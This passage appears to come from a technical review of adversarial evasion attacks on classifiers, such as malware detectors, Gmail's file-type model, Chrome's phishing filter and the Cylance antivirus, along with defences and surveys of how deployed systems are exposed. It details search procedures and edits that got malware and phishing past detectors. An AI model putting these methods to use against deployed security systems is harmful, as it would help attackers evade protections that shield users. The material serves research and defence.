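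Nafez and colleagues measured the damage by the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. Attacks crafted on the public models raised the private models' average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. The researchers report that these attacks were often nearly as effective as attacks crafted with access to the private model, and that the weakness remained after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of speech. The attacks were meant to garble the transcript. Forcing the model to produce a chosen transcript would be harder.

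A fine-tuned model inherits both its architecture and its starting parameters from the base model, so we cannot tell from this result alone which of the two lets the attack transfer. The defence proposed by Nafez and colleagues fine-tunes the private model partly on noise crafted against the public model, and penalises changes that the noise causes in the private model's internal representation of the recording. The word error rate under attack fell to 27.8%. The architecture and starting parameters had not changed, so neither is enough for an attack to transfer well.

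The protection was weaker against an attacker who knew about the defence. Nafez and colleagues considered an attacker who starts from the same public model and applies the same defensive training to different recordings. The first version of their defence used only noise crafted on the public model, and attacks crafted on this attacker's model still transferred effectively. They therefore added noise computed from the public and private models together, which made the private model much more resistant to the informed attacker but somewhat less resistant to attacks from the public model. The penalty on internal changes restored part of the lost resistance.

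### Matching the target or choosing a better surrogate

A surrogate can do well because it matches the target or because its attacks work against many models. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) provide a matrix in *Defense That Attacks* that lets us separate the two effects. They trained hardened versions of 36 image networks and used small networks from four families to attack larger ones on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the targets' average error rate under attack.

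| Surrogate | Hardened target | Ordinary target |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened | 86.8% | 73.4% |
| Ordinary | 51.9% | 67.1% |

Using a hardened surrogate instead of an ordinary one raised the error of hardened targets by 34.9 points and that of ordinary targets by 6.3. The average, 20.6 points, is the general advantage of hardened surrogates. Matching the surrogate to the target's type adds 14.3 points to this advantage when the target is hardened and subtracts 14.3 when it is ordinary. Using a hardened surrogate therefore mattered more than matching the target's type, and an attacker who knew the target was ordinary would still have done better with a hardened surrogate.

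The same calculation on the ImageNet averages of Fenaux and colleagues, with the median defended surrogate, gives a similar gain from matching, 13.8 points. However, it shows a general advantage of 11.3 points for undefended surrogates rather than defended ones. The similar gains from matching may be a coincidence, since the studies differed in several ways. Awad and colleagues used a different attack and allowed changes of up to 16 levels per pixel value, four times the limit used by Fenaux and colleagues. They had also hardened their models only against changes of up to 2 levels, so their hardened models may have been closer to ordinary ones.

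The larger limit could explain much of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues object that changes of 16 levels can damage an image enough to confuse many models, whether or not the models share a weakness. In their own test at that limit, a simple gradient attack from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three other ordinary models 6.2% of the time on average. The same attack from a hardened Swin-B fooled four ordinary models 78.5% of the time. Switching to a surrogate that differed from the targets in defence status, and from most of them in architecture, raised the success rate by more than 70 percentage points.

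An attacker who can identify the target's architecture can still benefit from using a closely related surrogate. Awad and colleagues found that attacks transferred strongly between ordinary models of the same design in different sizes, such as DenseNet121 and DenseNet201. They point out that an attacker who cannot identify the architecture would do better to choose a surrogate whose attacks work across designs. Their architecture comparison supports this advice. Attacks built on hardened surrogates did more damage than those built on ordinary ones, both within and between the two main groups of image networks, convolutional networks and transformers, with only a minor irregularity when transformers attacked other transformers.

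The difference between a matching surrogate and a good one is clearest with purifiers, programs that clean an image before it reaches a classifier. Some blur or compress the image, while others use diffusion, which adds noise and then rebuilds the image with a generative model. Wang and colleagues placed various purifiers in front of the same classifier and compared three surrogate purifiers, two that blur and DDIM, which uses diffusion.

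| Target | DDIM surrogate | Mean-filter surrogate | Gaussian-filter surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 94.2% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Gaussian filter | 96.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| JPEG compression | 82.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% |
| DiffPure, which uses diffusion | 63.6% | 7.4% | 7.8% |
| Average of nine targets | 80.4% | 41.2% | 45.4% |

Against a blurring filter, an attacker who knew the type and used a matching surrogate gained at most six points in success rate over one who always used DDIM. Against diffusion, using a blurring surrogate lowered the success rate by more than 50 points. DDIM also did far better than the blurring surrogate against JPEG compression, which belongs to neither group. Wang and colleagues suggest that a strong purifier leaves few ways to fool the classifier, and that changes that survive it tend to survive weaker purifiers too. In all these tests the attacker had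 the actual classifier behind the purifier, so success rates would probably be lower for someone who had to guess both the classifier and the purifier.

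## Experiments in which queries replace knowledge

An attacker who can query the target can change the malicious input, submit it and use the answer to choose the next change. This removes the need to guess which surrogate resembles the target. The method works the same way on a random forest as on a neural network, but the resulting input is specific to the target because the attacker has kept only the changes that worked on it.

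An attacker makes faster progress when the target returns a score than when it returns only a label. In the earlier example of three rules that vote on a file, adding a fifth font lowers the score from three votes to two but does not change the label. An attacker who sees the score keeps the fonts and tries something else, while one who sees only the label gets "malicious" both times and cannot tell that the change helped.

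### A genetic search guided by scores

In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) tested a score-guided attack called EvadeML on two PDF malware detectors. One was an open-source copy of PDFrate, trained on the same files but with only the 135 documented features. The other was Hidost, a support vector machine with a curved boundary. Each of Hidost's 6,087 features is 1 if the file has an object at a particular structural path, meaning a position in the PDF's tree of objects, and 0 if it does not.

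EvadeML is a genetic search, which imitates natural selection:

1. Make 48 variants of the malicious file by randomly deleting, inserting or replacing objects, with new objects taken from benign PDFs.
2. Open each variant in a sandbox and check that it still tries to contact the same internet addresses as the original.
3. Get the detector's score for each variant and rank the working ones by how benign they look.
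4. Replace broken variants with the original file or one of the best variants so far, then change them all at random again.
5. Stop when a working variant passes the detector, or after 20 generations.

The attack includes some mimicry. Xu and colleagues collected 179 benign documents and took the new objects from the three that the target scored as most benign. They also needed to know roughly which features the detectors used. They edited the object structure because both detectors examine it, and would have edited the embedded scripts if the detectors had examined those instead.

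EvadeML found a working variant that evaded each detector for all 500 malicious files. On one desktop computer, this took just under six days for the PDFrate copy (an average of 16 minutes per file) and about two days for Hidost (5 minutes per file). Most of that time was spent in the sandbox, which could test 1,000 variants an hour. At that rate, if every variant went through both the sandbox and the detector, EvadeML made an average of at most about 270 queries per file for the PDFrate copy and 80 for Hidost.

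These averages are low partly because EvadeML records sequences of edits that worked and tries them on later files. Against the PDFrate copy, one single-edit sequence worked on 155 files, and 15 sequences were enough for 400 of the 500. The other 100 files needed sequences of 48 to 354 edits, apparently because the detector had originally scored them as more clearly malicious. An attacker with only one file to disguise would have no earlier successes to reuse.

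EvadeML's perfect success rate does not measure the value of queries alone. In the best-informed mimicry attack on PDFrate, which used no queries, 95 of 100 files scored below 50%. EvadeML's attacker could also delete and replace objects, while the earlier attackers mostly added decoy content. Xu and colleagues chose their 500 files from 10,980, keeping only those that ran in their sandbox, survived repackaging and triggered both detectors. They argue that this does not favour the attacker, since a malware author could build a test suited to any particular file.

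### Hidost's reported robustness

Šrndić and Laskov, who developed Hidost, had reported in 2013 that it was very hard to evade. In a test with 5,000 malicious files, the number that Hidost missed rose only from 28 to 30 under what they called the "strongest conceivable mimicry attack". They had no rigorous explanation, but suspected that the model's complex nonlinear transformation made it hard for an attacker to work out how changes to the file would affect the classification.

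EvadeML tries changes and keeps those that lower the classifier's score, so it does not need to work out how the score is computed, however complicated the function. The mimicry test had shown that Hidost resisted one way of choosing changes, which is much weaker than showing that it resists every attacker.

The mimicry test was also limited to adding content, and it altered only lists of features. The freedom to delete content helped EvadeML but doesn't fully explain the result, because 761 of the 2,859 variants that evaded Hidost only added features, which the mimicry test had also allowed. Another 21 only removed features, and 2,077 did both.

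Hidost also missed many of the files before any attack. Of the 1,384 malicious files that worked after repackaging, it detected only 502, while the PDFrate copy detected 1,378. Hidost's training files came from a different collection, and repackaging may have removed some of the structures it relied on. Hidost's error rate of 0.56% in the developers' test was a poor predictor of its performance on these files.

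Xu and colleagues also tested the variants that evaded each detector on the other detector. Variants made for Hidost also evaded the PDFrate copy for 388 of the 500 files, but variants made for the PDFrate copy evaded Hidost for only two. They attribute the difference to the features. Changing the structural paths that Hidost uses also changes the counts and sizes that PDFrate uses, but an attacker can change those counts and sizes without much effect on the paths. The detectors also differ in model type and training data, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the features.

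### A search with accept-or-reject answers

Xu and colleagues suggested that hiding the scores might make their attack infeasible. Dang, Huang and Chang (2017) tested this in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* with EvadeHC, an attack that receives only an accept or reject decision from the detector for each file.

EvadeHC applies a sequence of random edits to the malicious file. The file stops being malicious after m edits, and the detector begins to accept it after r edits. If r is smaller than m, the attacker has found a file that is both malicious and accepted. Otherwise, m − r shows how close the sequence came. For example, if one sequence breaks the malware after 42 edits but needs 60 to get past the detector, its score is −18. If another breaks it after 45 and needs 50, its score is −5, so it is a better place to continue.

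In each round, EvadeHC tries 20 sequences of changes and keeps the best five. For each of these, it returns to the point three quarters of the way from the start to where the malware broke, and starts new sequences there. The attacker gets a graded measure of progress from yes-or-no answers by finding m, the step at which the malware breaks, and r, the step at which the detector accepts the file. Binary search reduces the number of tests needed to find them, but it assumes that a broken file stays broken and an accepted file stays accepted.

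Dang and colleagues tested their attack, EvadeHC, on the same 500 malicious files as Xu and colleagues, and it evaded both PDFrate and Hidost with all of them. Against PDFrate, most files needed at most 494 detector queries, and the hardest needed up to 786. Against Hidost, the attack needed at least 427 queries. It also needed many sandbox tests, up to about 1,240 for most files against PDFrate.

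A random search that queried the detector once per sequence also succeeded on every file, but it needed about 1,500 queries for most of the PDFrate files. Using earlier query results to guide the search therefore reduced the number of queries but was not necessary for success.

EvadeHC, like EvadeML, took about five minutes per file on average against Hidost, but the times are not comparable because Dang and colleagues had nine machines for sandbox tests, with a combined capacity 18 times that of Xu and colleagues' desktop. To compare the attacks directly, Dang and colleagues made both detectors stricter, limited each attack to 2,500 detector queries per file and stopped EvadeML from reusing successful edits. The table shows the percentage of files that evaded detection. The usual thresholds are 0.5 for PDFrate and 0 for Hidost.

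| Detector | Threshold | EvadeHC, labels only | EvadeML, scores | Random search, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDFrate | 0.45 | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| PDFrate | 0.40 | 67 | 52 | 38 |
| PDFrate | 0.35 | 35 | 26 | 5 |
| Hidost | −0.25 | 100 | 100 | 84 |
| Hidost | −0.50 | 86 | 72 | 57 |
| Hidost | −0.75 | 62 | 50 | 8 |

EvadeHC did at least as well as EvadeML in every row, although it got less information from the detector. Dang and colleagues think this is because EvadeHC also learns from the sandbox, using it to measure how many edits a file can take before it breaks, while EvadeML uses the sandbox only to discard broken files.

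The comparison has two weaknesses. The limit applied to detector queries but not to sandbox tests, which EvadeHC uses heavily. Dang and colleagues also tuned EvadeHC's settings on 100 of the same files but kept most of the settings Xu and colleagues had chosen for EvadeML. The results show that hiding scores is not enough to stop an attacker, but they do not show that scores are useless. An attack that combined scores with EvadeHC's use of the sandbox might do better than EvadeHC or EvadeML.

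Dang and colleagues describe their attacker as knowing nothing about the detector or its features. However, EvadeHC's editing tool changes a PDF's objects, which both detectors examine. If the tool had changed only parts of the file that the detector ignores, queries would not have helped. Queries replaced knowledge of the model type, but the choice of tool still reflected some knowledge of the features.

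### Exploring around accepted inputs or training a surrogate

An attacker can also use queries to build a surrogate classifier. In *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2017) compared this approach with a simpler search. Both attackers knew the features and could make 1,000 queries, which returned only labels, before they had to produce 2,000 attack inputs.

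- **Exploration.** The attacker starts with one accepted input, queries random variations of it and adds those that pass to the collection. The attack inputs are small variations and blends of the inputs in this collection.
- **Reverse engineering.** The attacker starts with one accepted and one rejected input and queries points near the middle of such pairs, where the decision boundary is likely to be. The answers serve as training data for a linear support vector machine. The attacker can then test any number of candidates on this surrogate without further queries.

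Sethi and Kantardzic ran both attacks on ten datasets, including spam, network intrusions and mouse movements that distinguish people from bots. The table gives the average percentage of attack inputs that passed for each of five types of target.

| Target | Exploration | Reverse engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 98 | 91 |
| Nearest neighbours | 97 | 93 |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | 93 | 86 |
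| Random forest | 90 | 73 |
| Decision tree | 83 | 62 |

Exploration worked better on average than reverse engineering against every type of target, and its success depended less on the type. Its success rate was 15 percentage points lower against the decision tree than against the linear target, compared with a 29-point drop for reverse engineering. The surrogate was linear in every case, so an attacker who knew that the target was a tree might have done better with a tree as the surrogate, but Sethi and Kantardzic did not test this. On the spam data, neither attack got more than 11% of its inputs past the decision tree, which relied on a few features that random changes mostly missed.

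Reverse engineering produced more varied attack inputs than the exploration attack, which made them harder to block. Sethi and Kantardzic simulated a defender who blocks anything close to the first 2,000 attack inputs, then had each attacker send 2,000 more. The defender blocked 45% of the exploration attack's new inputs on average, but none of the new inputs from reverse engineering on eight of the ten datasets.

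Part of this difference comes from the experiment's settings. The attacker with a surrogate made variations five times as large as the exploring attacker's, because the surrogate could filter out those likely to fail. When the exploring attacker made larger variations, more of them failed. On three of the harder datasets, the success rate of reverse engineering levelled off at about 85% after roughly 1,500 queries.

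With 1,000 queries each, both attacks also got at least 97% of their inputs past classifiers trained with Google's cloud prediction service, which did not disclose its model type. In the spam test, every input from the reverse-engineering attack passed, even though its surrogate model classified only 48% of the original data correctly.

These success rates are better evidence of how the two methods compare than of how easily an attacker could get working malware or spam past a real detector. Sethi and Kantardzic counted any accepted list of numbers as a success, whether or not it corresponded to something harmful. On three datasets, the targets also accepted at least 98% of the exploring attacker's queries, which left little for an attacker to learn by either method.

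### Which changes were needed

EvadeML's longest sequence against Hidost contained 85 edits but changed only 23 features, and many of the edits were unnecessary. In *MAB-MALWARE*, Song, Li and colleagues (2020) developed a label-only attack on Windows malware detectors that removes such edits. It treats each type of edit, together with any content it inserts, as having an unknown chance of success. The attack favours edits that have worked often but continues to try those it has seldom used.

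When a file passes, MAB-Malware removes the edits one at a time and checks whether the file still passes. It also tries replacing each remaining edit with a smaller one. It credits the success only to the edits that prove necessary. In most cases, one or two edits were enough.

Song and colleagues tested the attack with 5,000 malicious files. Of these, 97.7% evaded MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, and 74.4% evaded EMBER, a boosted-tree detector. They also ran the attack from *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, which gives credit to every edit in a successful file. Within 60 attempts per file, that attack did no better than choosing edits at random. Song and colleagues blame this on misplaced credit and on a search space too large for so few attempts.

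The edits needed for evasion also gave some idea of how each detector worked. MalConv and EMBER were mainly vulnerable to changes in the distribution of a file's bytes, and edits of only a few bytes had almost no effect on them. Three commercial antivirus engines were often vulnerable to small structural changes, which suggests that they relied partly on fixed signatures. The commercial engines were still harder to evade overall, with success rates between about 32% and 48%. Against two of them, MAB-Malware raised the success rate by only 8% to 9% over random edits, and against the third it made almost no difference in the end.

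Inputs found through queries may also work on other targets. Song and colleagues report that more than 80% of the successful attacks transferred between the machine-learning detectors, even though MalConv and EMBER differ in both model type and features. Detectors of different types can therefore share a weakness if the same edit affects what both measure. But fewer than 7% of the attacks transferred between these detectors and the commercial engines.

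Song and colleagues had to rewrite the editing tools to keep the malware working. In a test on 50 programs, 96% of files behaved as before after a single edit with the rewritten tools, compared with 37% with the tools from the earlier attack. An attacker who relied only on the detector's answers would have counted many broken files as successes.

### Limits on queries

A limit on queries would slow these attacks. At ten submissions a day, for example, 494 queries would take about seven weeks. Using several accounts would shorten this, but the attacker may lose accounts when submissions are flagged, as the work on query prices showed. EvadeML reuses successful edits, so each later file would need fewer queries. A limit has no effect on an attacker who can test a copy of the detector offline.

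The query counts for PDFrate and Hidost date from 2016 and 2017, and the commercial engines in Song and colleagues' tests are also several years old. These results are therefore a poor basis for deciding how many queries a service could safely allow today.

A defender might instead recognise the probing queries. Dang and colleagues note that their attack usually submits hundreds of similar files, and suggest that a detector could store past submissions and look for such groups, but they did not test this. In a related blocking experiment by Sethi and Kantardzic, the defender reacted to finished attack inputs, not to the 1,000 queries that came before them.

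Dang and colleagues also suggest giving random answers for files that score close to the threshold, since few ordinary files do. This could mislead EvadeHC's binary search, which relies on every answer being correct, but they did not test it. The stricter thresholds in their comparison made evasion less successful, but they did not measure how many more benign files the detectors would have flagged.

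EvadeML and EvadeHC were both tested against detectors that did not change during the attack. A defender could take away that fixed target by retraining the detector on suspicious submissions, but Xu and colleagues warn that this is expensive and creates a new risk. If the system retrains automatically without knowing the true labels, an attacker may be able to submit files that train it to make errors.

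## Deployed systems and the habits of real attackers

Thorough malware scanning is too slow and expensive to run on every email attachment, so large services often scan in stages. Nasr and colleagues describe a quick check for known signatures, followed by a program that identifies the file type and a specialised scanner that examines files of that type closely. In Gmail, Google's neural network Magika does part of the file-type identification. An attacker who causes Magika to misidentify a PDF may be able to keep it from reaching the PDF scanner, which is easier than evading that scanner.

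At the time of the study, Gmail used a version of Magika with the same parameters as the one Google had published. Nasr and colleagues suspected this and confirmed it by sending samples through Gmail with Google's permission. They could therefore start with complete knowledge of a deployed model, then remove parts of that knowledge and measure the effect.

### Attacking Gmail's file-type model with full knowledge

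Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. The attack uses the model's gradient to find the bytes that most affect its output, tries new values for them and keeps the single change that most increases the model's error. It repeats this until the model misclassifies the file. Nasr and colleagues adapted the attack from a method for attacking language models.

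The first test did not require the altered files to still work. It used 1,130 files, ten of each type that Magika recognised. Changing fewer than three bytes fooled the model on more than half of them, and changing ten fooled it on nearly all. Three bytes are a negligible part of a file of several megabytes but about 0.2% of what Magika reads, similar in size to the changes in other adversarial attacks.

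The 90% success rate with 13 changed bytes comes from a second test, in which the attack preserved the file format and changed only bytes that do not affect what the file does. The test covered seven common formats, including PDF, Word and JavaScript. Office documents needed the most changes, but the attack succeeded on all seven formats when there was no limit on changes.

These figures measure how often the attack fooled Magika, which is easier than getting malware through Gmail. Nasr and colleagues demonstrated the full attack by sending a malicious PDF to a second account of their own. They had chosen a file that popular antivirus scanners already missed, and they also had to get past Gmail's file-name rules and older tools for recognising file types. Their workaround could stop the file from opening normally on some computers. They confirmed that the malicious functions still worked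 in the files used for this demonstration, but did not confirm this for other files.

### Replacing missing knowledge with computation

Nasr and colleagues then considered a defender who keeps the deployed model private. The attacker still has Magika's published architecture and training code and can collect similar training data, but has to train substitute models and hope that attacks on them transfer to the deployed one. The table shows the results without format limits.

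| What the attacker lacks | With one substitute | With many substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% success with 10 changed bytes (real model) | Not needed |
| The trained parameters | 35% success with 10 changed bytes | Close to an attack on the real model |
| The parameters and the exact architecture | Lower than with the same architecture | Higher, but with no guarantee of success |
| The parameters and the exact choice of bytes that the model reads | Much lower than with the same choice of bytes | Above 90% |

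In the second row, the substitute differs from the target only in its random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the order of the training files. Having the exact parameters was therefore worth 55 percentage points to an attacker who already knew the model type and architecture. (The text of the paper gives 90% as the success rate for ten bytes, while the caption of a graph gives it for five.)

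An attacker can recover most of this loss by training several substitutes with different seeds and looking for changes that fool all of them. A change that exploits a peculiarity of one substitute usually fails on the others, so a change that fools them all is more likely to work on the target. Even one additional substitute improved transfer considerably.

In the architecture test, Nasr and colleagues varied the number of layers and the size of the filters that scan the input, and required every substitute to be at least 95% accurate. In the preprocessing test, the defender shifted the three blocks of bytes by amounts unknown to the attacker, who trained up to 4,096 substitutes with different shifts. An attacker who could query the target needed less computation, because the target's outputs for a series of probe files narrowed down the likely shifts.

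Every substitute was a neural network of the same general design as Magika. The results therefore show how much an attacker who knows the model type loses by not knowing the parameters or the preprocessing, but not how much an attacker would lose by guessing the wrong type. They also suggest that an attacker who can train only one substitute needs the exact parameters far more than one who can train thousands.

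### Preprocessing with a secret key

Before designing their own defence, Nasr and colleagues tried two existing ones. One of them, adversarial training, made the model resist small changes, but attacks that changed more bytes than it was trained against almost always succeeded. The training also lowered accuracy on ordinary files, and even a small drop matters in a service with millions of users. Accuracy fell from 99% to 97% after training against ten-byte changes, and below 90% after training against 15-byte changes.

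The second defence, similarity unpairing, adjusts the public model so that its gradients point in different directions from those of the private model. This lowers the cosine between the surrogate and target gradients in the transfer formula discussed earlier. The defence weakened attacks that used only the public model, but an attacker who knew about it could make more substitutes in the same way and attack them together. As the attacker added substitutes, the number of bytes they had to change fell sharply.

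Their own defence transforms the bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. It borrows from AES, a standard encryption method that repeatedly substitutes and mixes the bytes in each 16-byte block. Changing one byte can then alter several of the bytes the model receives, in a way that depends on the key. An attacker who trains a substitute model with a different key learns which changes would mislead a model whose input is scrambled differently from the target's.

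The defence applies only one round of this mixing because accuracy falls with each added round. One round would be far too weak to protect a secret message, but here the attacker never sees the scrambled bytes and can observe only how Gmail treats the file. The same block always produces the same scrambled block, so the model can still learn the patterns that distinguish file types. A variant in which each block also depends on the one before it reduced accuracy much more. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

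Nasr and colleagues tested the defence against an attacker who trained 512 substitutes, each with its own key and seed, and looked for changes that fooled all of them. They report that a well-resourced attacker now has to change 50 bytes to succeed just 20% of the time. Google has deployed the defence in Gmail, so the published attacks should no longer work there.

The 20% figure applies to transfer attacks, and Nasr and colleagues list several other ways round the defence. An attacker who obtains the parameters and the key can still compute a tailored attack, and one who can make many queries can search for changes directly. Changing many bytes at random also makes the model misclassify, and some of the 20% may be ordinary errors of this kind. They also accept that examples crafted on unrelated models might transfer. Their conclusion that having the public version gives an attacker "no advantage"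 therefore goes further than their tests support, since they tried only some of the ways an attacker might use it.

### Whether to publish the model

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that publishing Magika may have made attacks easier. In their results, an attacker with the real model needed neither training data nor substitute models. They still defend publication, arguing that open models let outside researchers find weaknesses in real systems and develop defences. Magika's developers had warned that it was not robust to adversarial attack and had invited researchers to send them examples. Nasr and colleagues published the code for their defence but withheld the code for the attack.

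Their study is only moderate evidence for the benefit of publication. All of its researchers worked at Google or Google DeepMind, and Magika's developers gave them the test files, so they could probably have done the same work on an unpublished model. The study is better evidence that a company can publish a model without giving attackers the exact version it relies on. Publication did harm mostly because the public and private versions had identical parameters. Publishing the architecture alone would have done less harm, much as announcing a defence does little harm when attackers would have guessed it anyway.

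### A phishing filter inside the browser

Some companies give attackers a copy of the classifier because it has to run on the customer's computer. *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (Liang, Su and colleagues, 2016) examines the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser, which then had more than a billion users. Google trained the filter on its own servers, out of attackers' reach, but the model ran inside the browser.

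Chrome first checked a page's address against lists of known malicious sites. If the address was not listed, the filter calculated a phishing score from features of the address and the page's structure and words. If the score was 0.5 or more, Chrome requested a further check from Google's servers. A phishing page that scored below 0.5 avoided this check, just as a file that Magika misidentifies may avoid the scanner designed for its type.

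Liang and colleagues read the browser's public source code and watched the program run. They found that the filter was a logistic regression model with 2,130 scoring rules. The first rule is a constant, and each of the others combines between one and four features. The score is

e^L / (1 + e^L), where L = W₁ + W₂P₂ + … + W₂₁₃₀P₂₁₃₀.

Each W is a rule's weight, and each P is the product of that rule's feature values, which lie between 0 and 1. A rule has no effect if any of its features is absent.

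They also recovered all the weights, but Google had disguised the features with a hash function, which turns a piece of text into a code that is practically impossible to reverse. The features were often guessable, so Liang and colleagues hashed large collections of text and looked for matching codes. Within about a dozen hours they identified 815 of the 1,009 features. This gave them 1,807 complete rules, or 84.8% of the total, including most of those with large weights. They recovered another 196 rules in part and knew only the weights of the remaining 127.

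Two of the rules show why the weights were useful. One, with a weight of about −1.27, indicates a legitimate page, and the other, with a weight of 2.52, indicates phishing. Suppose a phishing page has L = 2, which gives a score of 0.88. Adding the features of the first rule lowers the score to 0.68, so the filter still flags the page. Removing the feature of the second rule instead lowers the score to 0.37, and the page passes. An attacker who did not know the weights might choose the less useful change.

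Liang and colleagues collected 100 recent phishing pages, added features typical of legitimate pages and removed those typical of phishing. Every altered page evaded the filter. The researchers knew the model type, nearly all the features that mattered and the exact weights, so the result measures the combined value of this knowledge. An attacker who knew only that the filter used logistic regression could infer that each rule has a fixed weight, but not which rules to target.

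### Cylance and Proofpoint

CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product owned by BlackBerry, also used a neural network to decide whether programs were malicious. In July 2019, researchers at the Australian company Skylight Cyber announced a way to bypass it. According to Tom's Hardware's *BlackBerry's Cylance AI Antivirus Defeated by Embarrassing Universal Bypass*, they analysed the product's engine and neural network, then modified malicious programs by adding selected text strings that they associated with a particular computer game. This changed the programs' scores enough to avoid detection.

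According to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the bypass worked on all of the ten most prominent malware samples of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger set of 384. The analysis, development and write-up took about a week.

BlackBerry and the researchers disagreed about how serious the problem was. BlackBerry (2019) denied that the method was universal and said it bypassed one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public security notice, described simple changes that worked on most known malicious files. Both accounts may be right, because a method can defeat one component on most files while other components still catch some of them. BlackBerry fixed its cloud-based scoring first and promised an update for customers'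 computers within days.

The Cylance attack was classifier-specific, because the researchers chose which strings to add by studying a particular model. It also resembled mimicry, since the strings gave malware some of the characteristics of a harmless program. Once the strings were found, adding them to another file required no gradient calculation or understanding of the model. An investigator who saw only the altered files could easily have concluded that the attacker knew nothing about the classifier.

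In the other 2019 case, Proofpoint's email filter put its scores in the headers of the messages it processed. Security researchers collected the scores, trained a copy of the classifier on them and used the copy to learn what kinds of content received favourable scores. They did not need the original classifier's parameters or access to Proofpoint's software. The US National Vulnerability Database lists the weakness as CVE-2019-20634.

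Researchers carried out both attacks, as is common in cases the literature calls "real-world". *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews published examples, mostly from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the non-profit MITRE. It counts a case as real only if it took place outside academic research, against the wishes of the organisation concerned, and with intent to harm. Many cases did not meet this standard. In some, academics attacked working products without malice, and it was unclear who else would have wanted to do so.

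### What phishers were doing in 2022

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of tailored attacks by criminals. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

They then examined data from a cybersecurity company whose detector used several image classifiers to recognise phishing pages, for example by their logos and login forms. They restricted their search to the 40 sites that phishing campaigns targeted most often in July 2022. The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs that month and sent 9,174 to human analysts because it could not classify them confidently. Two of the researchers inspected about 4,600 of these, stopping when they had found 100 that might have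 been adversarial examples. Most of the pages they discarded were unlike anything in the training data, such as pages with a new logo.

The table shows what the 100 pages contained. The counts add up to 147 because some pages used more than one method.

| Change | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
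| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login words | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

Phishers have used many of these methods for decades to stop software from reading text in images. The methods are classifier-agnostic because they require only a rough idea of what a detector checks. Most are not mimicry, because a phishing page already imitates a legitimate site to deceive people, and the attacker makes that imitation slightly worse. The attacker hopes that the software will fail to recognise the brand but the victim will still recognise it.

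Apruzzese and colleagues consider it unlikely that the phishers had computed gradients, but they do not claim to have ruled it out. In slides for a 2023 conference talk, they wrote, "We cannot prove it (yet)." It is very hard to tell from a finished page whether its author used a calculation or an educated guess.

A further reason for caution is that the study looked only at pages about which the detector was uncertain. The sample would have excluded any page that an attacker had made the detector confident was harmless, which is the result a careful attacker with a good surrogate would aim for. The study is good evidence that simple methods were common and sometimes effective, but much weaker evidence of how often criminals used tailored attacks that worked well.

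### What a contest shows about effort

Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors while keeping the pages' appearance. The detectors returned scores, and teams could query them without limit. The organisers ranked teams by number of evasions and broke ties by fewest queries. Four teams evaded all seven detectors with all ten pages.

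| Place | Queries |
|---|---|
| First | 320 |
| Second | 343 |
| Third | 608 |
| Fourth | 9,982 |

The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, first planned to train copies of the detectors. They dropped this plan because it would have required too many queries to beat the leading team, and relied on their knowledge of web pages instead. They submitted their last entry on day 42, while the third-placed contestant, who worked alone, finished on day 12. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that counting queries can hide the time and expertise behind an attack.

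The teams' labour differed less than the dates suggest, because the winners deliberately waited to see what their rivals would do. The rules also influenced the choice of method. If the contest had penalised working hours instead of queries, the same scientists might have trained surrogates. The fourth-placed team used about 31 times as many queries as the winners, but it probably automated its attack, which may have taken little human effort.

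### What deployed systems let outsiders see

Knowing a classifier's type is less useful when the classifier is only one of several obstacles. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook, where one of them worked on security, blocks spam in four layers:

- The first looks for automated activity.
- The second looks for fake or stolen accounts.
- The third looks for behaviour unlike that of ordinary users.
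- The fourth examines the content itself, for example with a neural network that recognises nudity.

A spammer has to get past all four layers and usually cannot tell which one blocked a post. Facebook may respond by deleting the post, banning the account, waiting, or asking for proof that the user is human, so the same post can produce different responses. The first layer also stops many attacks that rely on rapid queries. Tailoring an image to the nudity detector would help only with the last layer.

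*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry to find out how much access outsiders usually have. The anonymous questionnaire ran from April to July 2023 and had 43 questions about the respondents, their AI projects and security. The researchers recruited unpaid participants through personal contacts, social media and online groups. About half the respondents had models in production, and 201 answered every question.

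Only 4.1% of respondents reported that outsiders could both submit inputs and obtain the model, which is what a white-box evasion attack requires. Another 34.6% let outsiders submit inputs but not see the model. In 7.4% of cases, outsiders could submit inputs but had no access to the outputs, the model or the training data. An attacker in that position has to use mimicry or a surrogate. Grosse and colleagues call for more research on transfer under these conditions.

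They also compared the number of queries that companies allowed with the number that published attacks needed.

| Queries allowed | Respondents | Published black-box attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | Not applicable |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | Not applicable |
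| No answer | 19.1% | Not applicable |

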